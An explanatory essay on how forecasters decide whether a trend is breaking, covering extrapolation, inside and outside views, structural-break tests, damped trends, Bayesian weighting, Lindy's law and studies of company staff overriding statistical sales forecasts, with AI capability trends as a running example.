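# When forecasters think a trend is breaking: extrapolation, judgment and the record of trend-break calls

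## Trends, breaks in trends and the two ways of forecasting them

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster works out how fast a quantity has been changing and assumes that it will keep changing at that rate. Companies forecast sales this way, governments forecast population, and researchers now forecast the abilities of AI systems. The method is cheap and quick, and it leaves little room for wishful thinking. But it ignores everything the forecaster knows about why the quantity changes. Sometimes that knowledge suggests that the rate will change, for example because a rule is about to change, a raw material is running short, or a new technique has just arrived. The forecaster then has two forecasts for the same date and has to decide how far to depart from the trend.

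Armstrong, Adya and Collopy (2001), in *Rule-Based Forecasting*, ask someone who knows the field which way "causal forces" will push a series over the forecast period. They call the series *contrary* if those forces disagree with its statistical trend. One of their examples is the volume of mail sent by members of the US Congress, where the forces obviously pointed to growth. If new rules in 1976 had made members pay for their own postage, the forces would have pointed down, and the same history would have led to a very different forecast.

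*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the results of many AI tests on one common scale. The best models gained 0.55 units a year on that scale, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Three more years at that pace would add 1.65 units and bring the best score to about 4.4 by October 2028. Progress could fall below that pace if something slows the drivers of the trend, or exceed it if AI systems start to speed up AI research itself.

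Knowing the direction of the causes helps somewhat. Armstrong and colleagues coded the causal forces for 126 yearly series and set aside the 22 where they could not tell the direction of the forces. For the other 104, using the forces cut the median percentage error by a little over 4 percent for forecasts one year ahead and by 12 percent for those six years ahead. The coders had limited knowledge of the fields involved, so an expert might do better. But their job was easier than announcing a break, because they had to judge only a direction, not a date or size.

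### What extending a line assumes

*Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data* (Armstrong, 2001) defines pure extrapolation as using only past values of the variable and assuming that it will keep behaving as it has. The forecaster must still choose what stays constant. Suppose a quantity stood at 50 a year ago and stands at 100 today. A fixed yearly gain and a fixed yearly growth rate both fit these two points perfectly, but the first gives 350 in five years and the second gives 3,200.

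For quantities that grow in proportion to their size, forecasters usually plot the data on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 1,600 to 3,200. Growth at a constant percentage rate (exponential growth) therefore appears as a straight line, and a bend in the line means the growth rate has changed. On an ordinary scale, the same series always seems to have only recently started growing fast, because the latest values are so much larger than the earlier ones.

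If $x_0$ is today's value and $d$ is the *doubling time*, the time the quantity takes to double, then after $t$ years

$$x(t) = x_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}, \qquad \log_2 x(t) = \log_2 x_0 + \frac{t}{d}.$$

The slope of the line is $1/d$, the number of doublings per year. Small disagreements about the slope lead to large disagreements about the future. After five years, 100 becomes 3,200 if the doubling time is one year, but only about 566 if it is two years.

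Forecasters can use what they know about causes to adjust the data before they extrapolate a trend. US gasoline prices rose between 1962 and 1981, and a naive extrapolation would have them keep rising. Armstrong shows that most of the increase was general inflation, apart from a run-up in 1979–1981 that he attributes to collusion among oil producers. Economists generally expect collusion to fail eventually, so he recommends replacing the values for those three years with a lower figure before making a long-range forecast.

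### A jump, a new slope or a ceiling

A trend break is a lasting departure from the past pattern, and it can take three forms. In a *jump*, the level changes once and the old slope then resumes. In a *slope change*, the growth rate changes. In a *levelling off*, growth slows toward a ceiling, often along an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, which looks exponential at first.

The table starts from 100 with a doubling time of one year. The jump multiplies the level by 1.41, which is half a doubling. The slope change shortens the doubling time from twelve months to eight. The levelling off follows a sigmoid with a ceiling $K$ of 1,000, given by $x(t) = K / \left(1 + (K/x_0 - 1)\,2^{-t/d}\right)$.

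| | After 1 year | After 5 years | Date it reaches 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 200 | 3,200 | 5 years |
| Jump | 283 | 4,525 | 4 years 6 months |
| Slope change | 283 | 18,100 | 3 years 4 months |
| Levelling off | 182 | 780 | never |

After one year the jump and the slope change have produced the same number, and four years later they differ by a factor of four. The sigmoid is only 9 percent below the trend after a year, a gap that noisy measurement could easily hide, and it ends up at a quarter of the trend. So "the trend is breaking" is not yet a forecast. Armstrong and colleagues advise forecasters to treat level and trend separately, since what they know may bear on one and not the other. (Statistical tests for a suspected break help, but they too need data from after it.)

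Forecasts of AI show the same spread. METR, which tests AI models, measures their "time horizon": the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reported that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that more recent data suggested a faster pace. If the long-run trend continues, they wrote, AI agents could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s; at the faster pace, they could do so as early as late 2026 or early 2027. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) instead fits a sigmoid to METR's data and projects a plateau in the near future, unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of the reasoning models that first appeared in 2024.

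### The inside view and the outside view

The best-known answer to how forecasters should weigh a story about causes against a record of past outcomes comes from psychology. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. A forecaster takes the *inside view* by reasoning from the particulars of the case (the plan, the people, the causes at work), and the *outside view* by reasoning from how similar past cases turned out. Those similar cases form the *reference class*, and the *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred among them. For example, to judge whether a job applicant will last a year, Armstrong would count how many of the last 50 people hired for that kind of job lasted that long.

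In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman tells the story behind the distinction. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. He asked everyone to write down how much longer a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how comparable teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could not think of any that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He also ranked this team slightly below average. The team debated this for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took eight years. By then the education ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used it.

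Fox's own written estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. He knew the relevant history but did not connect it with the forecast. *Knowledge of Previous Tasks* gives psychologists' standard explanation, which is that people predicting how long a task will take attend to "singular" information about that task and ignore "distributional" information about earlier ones, even when they remember it.

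The story is little more than an illustration. Fox's figures came from one man's memory, and Kahneman himself calls their accuracy a fluke. He wants forecasters to start with the base rate and then adjust it for the particulars of the case.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that cost forecasts for rail projects had an average error of 44.7 percent, with no improvement over 70 years of data. None of several hundred cost and demand forecasts for transport projects had used a reference class, which is a set of similar past projects. Flyvbjerg recommends choosing such a class, establishing the distribution of its outcomes, and placing the new project within that distribution. The class has to be broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, and people can argue at length about how broad that is.

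It is unclear how far this evidence applies to trends. Flyvbjerg attributes part of the error to promoters who deliberately understated costs to win funding, and someone extending a published data series has no funding to win. He also concedes that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes, which would include some of the trend breaks people care about most.

### Where a trend line belongs

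Extrapolating a trend belongs to the inside view in the original distinction, although people often call the trend line "the outside view" and any argument for a break "the inside view". The textbook team made its two-year guess by extending the pace of the first chapters to the rest. Kahneman says that "extrapolating was a mistake", because the early chapters were the easier ones, enthusiasm was at its peak, and nobody allowed for the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic tangles to come. *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005), a mailing-list post, passes on a summary of the theory by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that also puts extrapolating trends on the inside.

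Usage has drifted since. In McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Lovallo himself calls it an outside-view technique to project how a business will do if it carries on as it is (the "momentum case"). In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo collected examples of how people around him used the two terms. He lists trend extrapolation under the outside view, and trend extrapolation *with an argument for why that trend is the right one* under the inside view. He recommends dropping both terms and naming the method used. One critic replied that the distinction is still useful, and that asking people what they mean would be enough.

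Most of the confusion clears up once the forecaster names the reference class. A plain trend line treats earlier stretches of the same series as the past cases and their usual growth as the base rate. This is a legitimate outside view, but it draws on only one series. A forecaster could instead collect other series with similar histories and count how many kept their slope for another five years, or collect past announcements of a break and count how many came true. These classes can lead to very different forecasts. The textbook team's own pace implied that it would finish in two years, but the record of other teams implied seven to ten, if they finished at all. A forecaster who extends a trend can therefore neglect base rates as easily as one who predicts a break.

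### Two errors with different costs

A forecaster who suspects a break can err by predicting one that does not happen (a false alarm) or by continuing to extrapolate the trend when it does break (a miss).

False alarms can come from calculation errors as well as bad theories. Armstrong recounts a case from a 1957 paper by the economist Robert Solow. The data for 1909 to 1949 fell along a straight line, except that the points from 1943 onward lay on a higher, parallel line, as they would after a jump. Solow spent about half a page on a hypothesis about this "structural shift" and cited other literature to support it. A year later another economist, Hogan, showed that the shift came from arithmetic mistakes.

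Which error looks worse depends partly on how forecasts are scored. In the example above, the trend gives 3,200 and the sigmoid 780. A forecaster who predicts 780 when the trend holds is off by 76 percent of the true value, while one who predicts 3,200 when growth follows the sigmoid is off by 310 percent. The two errors are the same size on a logarithmic scale.

Missing a downturn leads to larger errors when the trend is exponential. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested language models as forecasters on 50 series generated from a standard model of epidemics, in which cases grow exponentially until an intervention turns them down. The models were given only the early part of each series. The more capable models did worse because they detected the exponential growth and extended it more aggressively, which pushed up the top of their forecast range while the bottom stayed where it was.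 On series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop, errors stayed bounded and the more capable models did better, as usual. The epidemic series turn down by design, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real trends break.

Sarma and colleagues describe the consequences of acting, or failing to act, on forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. If AGI comes early and governments have not prepared, dangerous systems may go into use without safeguards, whereas early preparation still produces testing capacity and trained staff even if AGI comes late. They also warn that hasty regulation favours large incumbents and discourages an amount of research that nobody will be able to measure. They add that the argument that being unprepared is worse than preparing too early can, if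 taken far enough, justify almost any precaution.

These harms are reasons to act on an unlikely break, but they don't make the break more likely. If a forecaster adjusts the probability to favor the less harmful mistake, the forecast becomes mixed with a decision, and nobody else can separate the two.

### What a fair track record needs

Anyone who predicts a break every year will eventually be right, so to judge such calls a reader needs to know when the forecaster made each one and by when the break should happen. Without a deadline, the forecaster can always say that the break is still coming. The reader also needs the number that the unbroken trend would have given, because a call deserves credit only if it was closer to the outcome than that number. The record also has to include the calls that failed.

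*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* scores all 40 technologies that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* had named as coming breakthroughs, allowing 10 to 15 years for each. Four of them passed 10 billion dollars in sales. A reader who heard only about those four would have thought much better of the magazine. The paper contrasts this record with a set of technology forecasts from 1967 by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of which later judges rated more than 40 percent successful. The comparison is shaky, since a sales threshold and a judge's verdict are different tests, and neither measures whether the forecasters beat a simple extension of existing trends.

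No such count is possible yet for AGI because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, no forecasts of it have resolved. Forecasters can build a record on narrower quantities that do resolve, such as a benchmark score by a stated date, but Sarma and colleagues warn that accuracy on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to forecasts of AGI.

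## Statistical rules for a series that may have changed course

A forecaster who suspects a break can use one of several statistical rules that fall between keeping the old trend line and discarding it. The rules differ mainly in how much weight they give a few recent points relative to a long history. An invented series shows how each rule changes a forecast.

Suppose a forecaster has five years of monthly figures. For the first 54 months, the quantity doubled every 7 months on average. Over the last six, it grew fast enough to double every 4. Average growth rose from 1/7 (0.143) doublings a month to 0.25, and the quantity multiplied by 2.8 in those six months, compared with 1.8 at the old pace. One year from now, the quantity would be about 3.3 times today's value at the old pace ($2^{12/7}$) and 8 times at the new one ($2^{12/4}$). Monthly growth is also noisy, with a standard deviation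 of 0.14 doublings, so the quantity in a typical month is about 10 percent above or below what the average pace would have given.

### Testing for a break

The forecaster can start by asking whether chance could explain the recent points. Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, showed how to test whether additional observations belong to the same regression as the earlier ones. In the usual version, the forecaster fits one equation to all the data and adds up the squared errors (SSE), then fits separate equations before and after the suspected date and adds up theirs. Splitting the data never makes the fit worse, so what matters is whether the fit improves by more than noise would produce. With $n$ observations, $k$ coefficients that may change and $m$ coefficients in the two equations together, the test statistic is

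$$F = \frac{(\text{SSE}_{\text{one}} - \text{SSE}_{\text{split}})/k}{\text{SSE}_{\text{split}}/(n-m)}.$$

In the invented series, each equation is just an average growth rate, and $F$ is about 3.2. This is below the 5 percent threshold of 4.0, so the test does not reject the hypothesis that growth continued at the old pace.

Even that threshold is too lenient here. It assumes that the forecaster fixed the date in advance, for instance because a new rule took effect that month, but people usually pick the date by looking for the bend. In the lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) explains the standard remedy, which the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out in 1993. The forecaster computes the statistic for each candidate date, takes the largest value, and compares it with a higher threshold. For one coefficient at the 1 percent level, the threshold rises from 6.6 to 12.2. The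 recommended search also skips dates in the first and last 15 percent of the sample, because estimates from only a few points are unreliable. In a 60-month series, that rules out the last nine months, which contain the whole surge. Hansen notes that these tests have little power near the end of the sample, the part that matters most for forecasting.

Andrews later proposed a test for this situation that compares the misfit of the last few points with the misfit of every earlier stretch of the same length. In the invented series, chance alone would make about 3 percent of six-month stretches at least as fast as the latest one. The first 54 months contain 49 overlapping six-month stretches, so a forecaster watching from the start should expect to have seen one or two that rose at least as fast without any change in the trend.

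Real data can be just as ambiguous, even with far more points. Hansen tests an equation for forecasting US GDP for a break, using quarterly figures from 1960 to 2011. The largest test statistic is 27, just over the 1 percent threshold of 26.7. But that threshold holds only for large samples, and when he simulates the test on data like his own, the p-value rises from 0.008 to 0.106. The best estimate of the break date is the end of 1980. One method gives a 90 percent interval of three years around that date, while another gives an interval from 1981 to 2011, which covers most of the sample but excludes the best estimate.

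A series may also have changed course more than once. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews the standard approach, which picks the set of break dates that minimises the total squared error. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since three breaks in 60 months already allow more than 30,000. *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) avoids this with an algorithm that evaluates each possible segment (1,830 in 60 months) and then finds the best way to combine them. A longer history does not make a break's date more precise, because only the observations near the break help much in dating it. Large breaks are easier to date than small ones.

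Even when a test finds a significant break, the forecaster may do better to ignore it, because estimating a new slope from a few points adds error that can outweigh the benefit of modelling a small break. Boot and Pick (2017), in *A near optimal test for structural breaks*, calculate that if the date is known, modelling the break is worthwhile once it shifts the forecast by more than one standard deviation of the forecast distribution. If the date has to be estimated from the same data, the threshold rises to as much as three. The surge in the invented series shifts the forecast by about 1.8 standard deviations, so it would be worth modelling if the forecaster knew when the pace had changed, and quite possibly not otherwise.

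Boot and Pick then tried their test on 130 US economic and financial series, using ten-year windows of monthly data. With the simplest model, Andrews's test, the usual one, found a break in 22 percent of the windows and theirs in about 10 percent. With a richer model, the figures were 11 and 4 percent. Where the tests signalled a break, using Boot and Pick's test instead of Andrews's cut the average squared forecast error by 5 to 7 percent. This modest gain came from ignoring breaks that Andrews's test would have flagged.

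### How much of the past to fit

The obvious response to a break is to fit only the data that came after it. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that this is often a mistake, because old data bias the estimate but also steady it. Suppose the forecaster averages growth over $v_2$ months since the break and $v_1$ months before it. If the break changed average growth by $\delta$ and the monthly noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared error of the estimate is

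$$\left(\frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2}\right)^2 \delta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{v_1+v_2}.$$

The first term is the bias from old data, and the second is noise. A longer window increases the bias but reduces the noise. For the invented series, with six months of data since the break, their sum is smallest when the forecaster adds one month from before it. Adding that month lowers the squared error by 7 percent compared with using only the six months, while fitting all five years nearly triples it.

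If the break is small, though, it is better to include the older data. Had the doubling time gone from 7 months to 6, fitting the full five years would give about a quarter of the squared error of fitting only the last six months, even though the full fit would include data from the old pace. Pesaran and Timmermann find that old data help most when the break is small, the series became noisier after it, and few data points have arrived since.

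With only six months of data, the new growth rate is also uncertain by 0.057 doublings a month, which compounds over twelve months to a factor of 1.6 in either direction. The eightfold forecast is therefore a range of roughly 5 to 13 times, before allowing for next year's ups and downs.

The formula requires the date and size of the break, which the forecaster doesn't know. In simulations where a large break came at observation 75 of 100, standard methods dated it on average to observation 62. Mostly because of such dating errors, calculating the ideal window from estimated values usually did slightly worse than the crude rule of keeping only the data after the estimated break.

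### Carrying the latest error forward

A forecaster can also leave the equation alone and shift its output. Economists call this an intercept correction, and it formalises what forecasters in companies and finance ministries already do by hand. In the invented series, the surge left today's value at 1.56 times the old line's value. Extending that line for another year gives only 2.1 times today's value. Raising the whole forecast by the same factor of 1.56 makes the line pass through the latest point and gives the 3.3 quoted earlier. A forecaster who "keeps the old slope" from today's value is therefore already assuming that a jump has happened.

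The effect of a correction depends on the equation. If the equation describes monthly growth, adding the recent surplus of 0.107 doublings in every future month produces the new slope and the eightfold forecast. Adding it only in the first month gives a 3.5-fold forecast, and halving it each month gives a 3.8-fold one. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, compare constant, one-off and tapering corrections. A constant correction removes the bias if the equation's intercept shifted once, before the forecast was due. But the latest error contains noise as well as any break, and carrying it forward more than doubles the variance of the forecast error. Here, a forecaster who projected last month's surplus alone would repeat that month's noise twelve times, and a typical month's noise would make the forecast wrong by a factor of 3.2. Averaging the surplus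 over six months reduces that factor to 1.6.

Clements and Hendry tested the corrections on UK wages, prices and unemployment in the 1980s, using a model estimated on data up to 1979. Margaret Thatcher's government and a deep recession had probably changed how the three were related. Three years ahead, the uncorrected model overpredicted wages by about 9 percent on average. Adding the latest error cut this bias to 3 percent but raised the standard deviation of the errors from about 4 percent to 12 percent, so the typical miss got larger. Adding the average of the last four errors worked better, cutting the typical miss from about 5 percent to 3 percent one year ahead, but almost all of this advantage was gone at three years.

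### Damping the trend

A damped trend lets growth fade as the forecast reaches further ahead. In the version by Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, the forecast $m$ steps ahead is

$$\hat{x}(m) = S + T\left(\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^m\right),$$

where $S$ is the current level, $T$ is the current trend per step, and $\phi$ sets how quickly the trend fades. A value of 1 gives the ordinary straight line and 0 gives no trend at all. In between, the forecast flattens toward a ceiling of $S + T\phi/(1-\phi)$. The software chooses $\phi$ by seeing which value would have forecast the past best.

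The best evidence on damping comes from the M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues began in 1982. The first compared automatic methods on 1,001 series of sales, economic and population data, and methods that extended a straight line tended to overshoot at long range. Gardner and McKenzie reran the same series with and without damping. Damping made little difference one step ahead, where the average error was 8.3 percent with it and 8.7 percent without. Twelve steps ahead, the errors were 16.7 and 19.9 percent. The median errors differed much less, so damping seems to have helped largely by avoiding a minority of very bad forecasts.

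In a subset of 111 series, the damped-trend method damped only about a fifth of the yearly series, most of which had strong trends, but more than 70 percent of the quarterly and monthly ones. A rival system that damped every series made some extremely large errors on strong trends. *Why the damped trend works* (2011) attributes the method's success to its flexibility about when to damp. On the series from the third M competition, the fitted parameters usually reduced the method to a simpler special case, and the damped trend remained a benchmark that other methods struggled to beat.

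This evidence against extending every trend at full strength applies less to a series that has grown exponentially for years. Damping the invented series on the logarithmic scale, starting from the new pace with $\phi = 0.9$, gives a forecast of only 3.1-fold growth over the next year. That's below the forecast from the old slope, because the method fades growth toward zero rather than toward its former rate. A forecaster who trusts the old pace could damp only the excess above it, which gives 5.3-fold growth.

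### Averaging, and where the weights come from

The forecaster can also average the candidates. Averaging the two growth rates gives $2^{(12/7+3)/2}$, or about 5.1. (Averaging 3.3 and 8 directly gives 5.6, since the larger number counts for more.) Pesaran and Timmermann consider a version that needs no break date, in which the forecaster averages forecasts made from every possible starting point. For the invented series, averaging the growth rates from every window of at least six months gives about 4.1, which is lower than 5.1 because most of the windows consist largely of old data.

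In their simulations, averaging over windows did better than the crude rule of keeping only the data after an estimated break when breaks were small, and worse when they were large. With a break three quarters of the way through 100 observations, averaging cut the squared error of the next forecast by 21 percent for a small break and 44 percent for a large one, compared with ignoring the break. The crude rule cut it by 14 and 60 percent. When there was no break, either method raised the error by 2 or 3 percent. These forecasts were only one step ahead, and a false alarm could do more harm in longer forecasts because an error in the slope grows with every further step.

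Equal weights are a convention. If the forecaster can say how plausible a break was beforehand, Bayes' rule supplies the weight. Let $B$ be the hypothesis that growth has moved to the 4-month pace for good, and $E$ the last six months of data. Then

$$P(B \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid B)\,P(B)}{P(E \mid B)\,P(B) + P(E \mid \text{no } B)\,P(\text{no } B)}.$$

If the noise is normally distributed, the six months of data are $e^{6\delta^2/2\sigma^2}$, or about six, times as likely under the new pace as under the old one. A forecaster who gave the break a 10 percent chance before seeing the data should now give it a chance of $0.6/(0.6+0.9)$, or 40 percent. Weighting the new growth rate by 40 percent and the old one by 60 percent gives a forecast of 4.7.

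| Chance of a break before the data | Chance after the data | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 3.5-fold |
| 5% | 24% | 4.1-fold |
| 10% | 40% | 4.7-fold |
| 25% | 67% | 5.9-fold |
| 50% | 86% | 7.0-fold |

Two people who agree completely about the data can therefore end up at opposite ends of the range. Using equal weights implies a prior of about 14 percent. The 4.7-fold figure is a compromise that neither hypothesis predicts, so a reader learns more from "40 percent for eightfold, 60 percent for 3.3-fold".

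The factor of six is also too high if the forecaster chose the 4-month pace because it fitted the latest points. A forecaster with no particular new pace in mind might instead have spread the possibilities in a bell curve around the old one, with a standard deviation as large as the change that later appeared. The factor then drops to about 1.9, which raises the probability of a change from 10 percent to only 17 percent.

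A jump spread over the last six months would explain the surge as well as a new slope would. If the forecaster gives a jump and a slope change a 10 percent chance each before seeing the data, the chance of a slope change after seeing it is 30 percent, compared with 40 percent if jumps are ignored.

Waiting helps a lot here, because nobody can fit a hypothesis to data that have not arrived. Another six months at the 4-month pace would multiply the odds by six again, raising the probability in the simple two-way calculation from 40 percent to 80 percent.

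### A rule for trends whose causes nobody understands

Sometimes a forecaster has neither a causal model nor a set of similar cases from which to draw a prior. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander proposes Lindy's Law as the default in that situation, which means expecting a process to last about as long again as it already has. He gives the example of walking past a geyser with a sign that says it last erupted 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour would be unlikely, because the walker would have to arrive at the very end of an enormous cycle. If the last eruption was ten minutes ago, another within the hour seems quite likely.

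The derivation needs one assumption, that the observer arrives at a random moment in the life of the process. Let $a$ be its age and $L$ its total lifetime. Then the fraction already over, $a/L$, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The process lasts at least $r$ more years exactly when that fraction is below $a/(a+r)$, so

$$P(\text{lasts at least } r \text{ more years}) = \frac{a}{a+r}.$$

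Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. Under the formula, the chance that it ends within the next two years is $1 - 7/9$, or 22 percent. The median remaining life is seven years, since $7/(7+7)$ is one half. The mean is infinite because the formula assigns so much probability to extremely long lives.

This makes "on average" ambiguous. The formula is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of surviving is $a/(a+r)$ raised to some power, and the random-arrival assumption sets that power to 1. For the *mean* remaining life to equal the trend's age, the power has to be 2, which makes the chance of an end within two years about 40 percent. Alexander adopts the Pareto assumption but admits that he doesn't know what it means in the case of AI.

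The rule happens to support the prior in the invented example. The old pace had lasted 54 months when the surge began, so the chance of its ending within the next six was $1 - 54/60$, or 10 percent. But that covers every way a trend can end, including a slowdown. If speed-ups account for half of it, the prior is 5 percent, and the data raise that to 24 percent. The new pace is only six months old, so the same rule gives it a one-in-three chance of lasting another year.

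Random arrival is a reasonable assumption for someone walking past a geyser, but much less plausible for a forecaster who is studying a series because its latest points look odd. The bigger problem is that the forecaster chooses the start date and the series. Alexander calls the 2019 date somewhat arbitrary and mentions 2017 as an alternative, which would lower the 22 percent to 18. Someone who thinks a new trend began with the reasoning models of 2024 would get 50 percent, and someone who sees AI as the latest stretch of a 70-year trend in computing would get 3 percent. Alexander offers the rule only as a default for people who treat AI as a black box, including those who expect its growth curve to flatten soon. He argues that anyone who claims to understand the causes should produce a model of them.

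## Company forecasters who override their sales projections

Companies that sell thousands of products usually let staff adjust their statistical sales forecasts. Software extends each product's past sales by one period, then marketing, sales and production staff meet and can change the result, for example because a promotion is coming. Actual sales are known within weeks, so researchers can score thousands of these overrides, which makes them the best-measured case of people departing from an extrapolation.

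*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) draws on more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in Britain: a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. An earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives the details. Each record contains the software's forecast, the final forecast and actual sales. The manufacturers forecast one month ahead and changed between 61 and 92 percent of their forecasts. The retailer forecast one week ahead and changed about 9 percent, but it had only four forecasters for some 26,000 forecasts a week.

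In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) measured error as the gap between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales. In their example, software predicts that a product will sell 600 units, a forecaster raises this to 650, and the company sells 580, so the error grows from 3 to 12 percent. An override reduces the error only if it moves the forecast in the right direction and by less than twice the gap between the software's forecast and actual sales.

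### Upward and downward changes

The forecasters made nearly 13,000 changes in all. The table compares the software's errors on those products with the errors after the change. (The means leave out the most extreme 2 percent of values.)

| | Number of changes | Mean error, before and after | Median error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% |
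| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% |

Together, the manufacturers' changes cut the mean error by 3.6 percentage points. If the companies had banned upward changes, the cut would apparently have been about 9 points, averaged over all the forecasts they changed. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that it would have exceeded 20 points, but that seems to be the average gain on the downward changes alone.

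Even the manufacturers' upward changes improved accuracy when measured by the median, so most of the harm came from a minority of very bad changes. Percentage errors also exaggerate the difference between upward and downward changes, because they count more heavily against forecasts that are too high.

When the manufacturers' staff raised a forecast, they were usually right that the software's figure was too low, typically by about 10 percent. But they typically raised it by 20 percent, about twice as much as they should have, and the final forecast was about 9 percent too high. When they lowered a forecast, the software's figure was typically 14 percent too high and the final forecast only 2 percent too low.

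If upward changes are twice as large as they should be, halving them should make the forecasts more accurate. Fildes and colleagues tested this on data they had held back. Halving the manufacturers' upward changes cut the median error from 21.7 to 18.1 percent, below the software's 21.0 percent. The mean error also fell but stayed above the software's. Halving the downward changes raised the mean error from 30 to 49 percent.

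Large changes went in the right direction more often than small ones. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, the larger half went in the right direction 74 percent of the time and the smaller half 55 percent, which is little better than chance. For downward changes the figures were 79 and 63 percent. Fildes and Goodwin think that people make a large change only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. They suspect that many small changes come from staff who want to show that they are doing their job.

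Whether small changes do much harm is less clear. The published study reports that they often damaged accuracy. But when the researchers cancelled the smaller half of the changes in the held-back data, the manufacturers' mean error rose for both upward and downward changes, and the median error fell only for upward ones. The time small changes take may be a better argument against them. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

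Forecasters also cut the median error by 6 percentage points when they raised a forecast after sales had risen, and by 12 when they lowered one after sales had fallen. Adjustments against the latest movement in sales made little difference. Fildes and colleagues suggest that the event behind an adjustment had often already begun to affect sales.

Two features of the companies limit how well these numbers measure judgment. The retailer's staff often gave as their "forecast" the amount of stock that shops would need to rarely run out, so their upward changes look worse than they were. The software was also poor. At the retailer, repeating last week's sales was more accurate than both the software and the staff. Some of the benefit of overriding therefore came from correcting a bad extrapolation, and there would have been less to gain from overriding a well-tuned one.

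### Later studies of overrides

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Overrides typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward changes usually improved it, particularly when they were large. There was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked. They seemed instead to react to cues with little or no predictive value.

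A large override does not always reflect good information. In the data behind *Effect Of Override Size On Forecast Value Add*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project, larger upward revisions reduced accuracy. Many of them came from pressure to hit financial goals.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports the most favourable recent result, from a field experiment with 24 merchants and 17,476 products at a chain that sells car parts. Letting the merchants override the forecasts that fed the stock-ordering algorithm raised profit by 4.9 percent on average. Because this was an experiment, it is better evidence of cause and effect than the company records. But the researchers also found that better forecasts don't necessarily raise profits, so the result doesn't show that the merchants forecast more accurately than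 the software.

### Special events in the laboratory

Company records don't show what a forecaster knew when changing a projection, but an experimenter can control it. Goodwin and Fildes (1999), in *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events*, had people forecast series in which occasional events, such as sales promotions, disturbed a regular pattern. The experimenters varied the pattern's complexity, the amount of noise, and how noticeable and informative the cue about the event was. They also varied whether and how people saw a statistical forecast.

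Subjects changed the statistical forecast in ordinary periods, when it was highly reliable and best left alone. When a special event was due, they ignored it, although it would have been an ideal baseline for adding the event's likely effect. Seeing the forecast improved their accuracy under some conditions, but much less than it could have.

A later experiment, *Forecasting from time series subject to sporadic perturbations*, measured the resulting errors. People's forecasts were too low for periods with promotions and too high for periods without them, as if sales in each kind of period had influenced their forecasts for the other. Giving them a statistical forecast made their answers less scattered but left both biases in place.

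Feedback does not reliably stop people from making harmful changes to forecasts. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept making them even though the screen showed that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

### Broken legs, real and imagined

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case for abandoning a formula. In his example, a formula gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but you then learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in its data. Overriding the formula is justified because the injury is certain and its effect on his plans is obvious without a theory.

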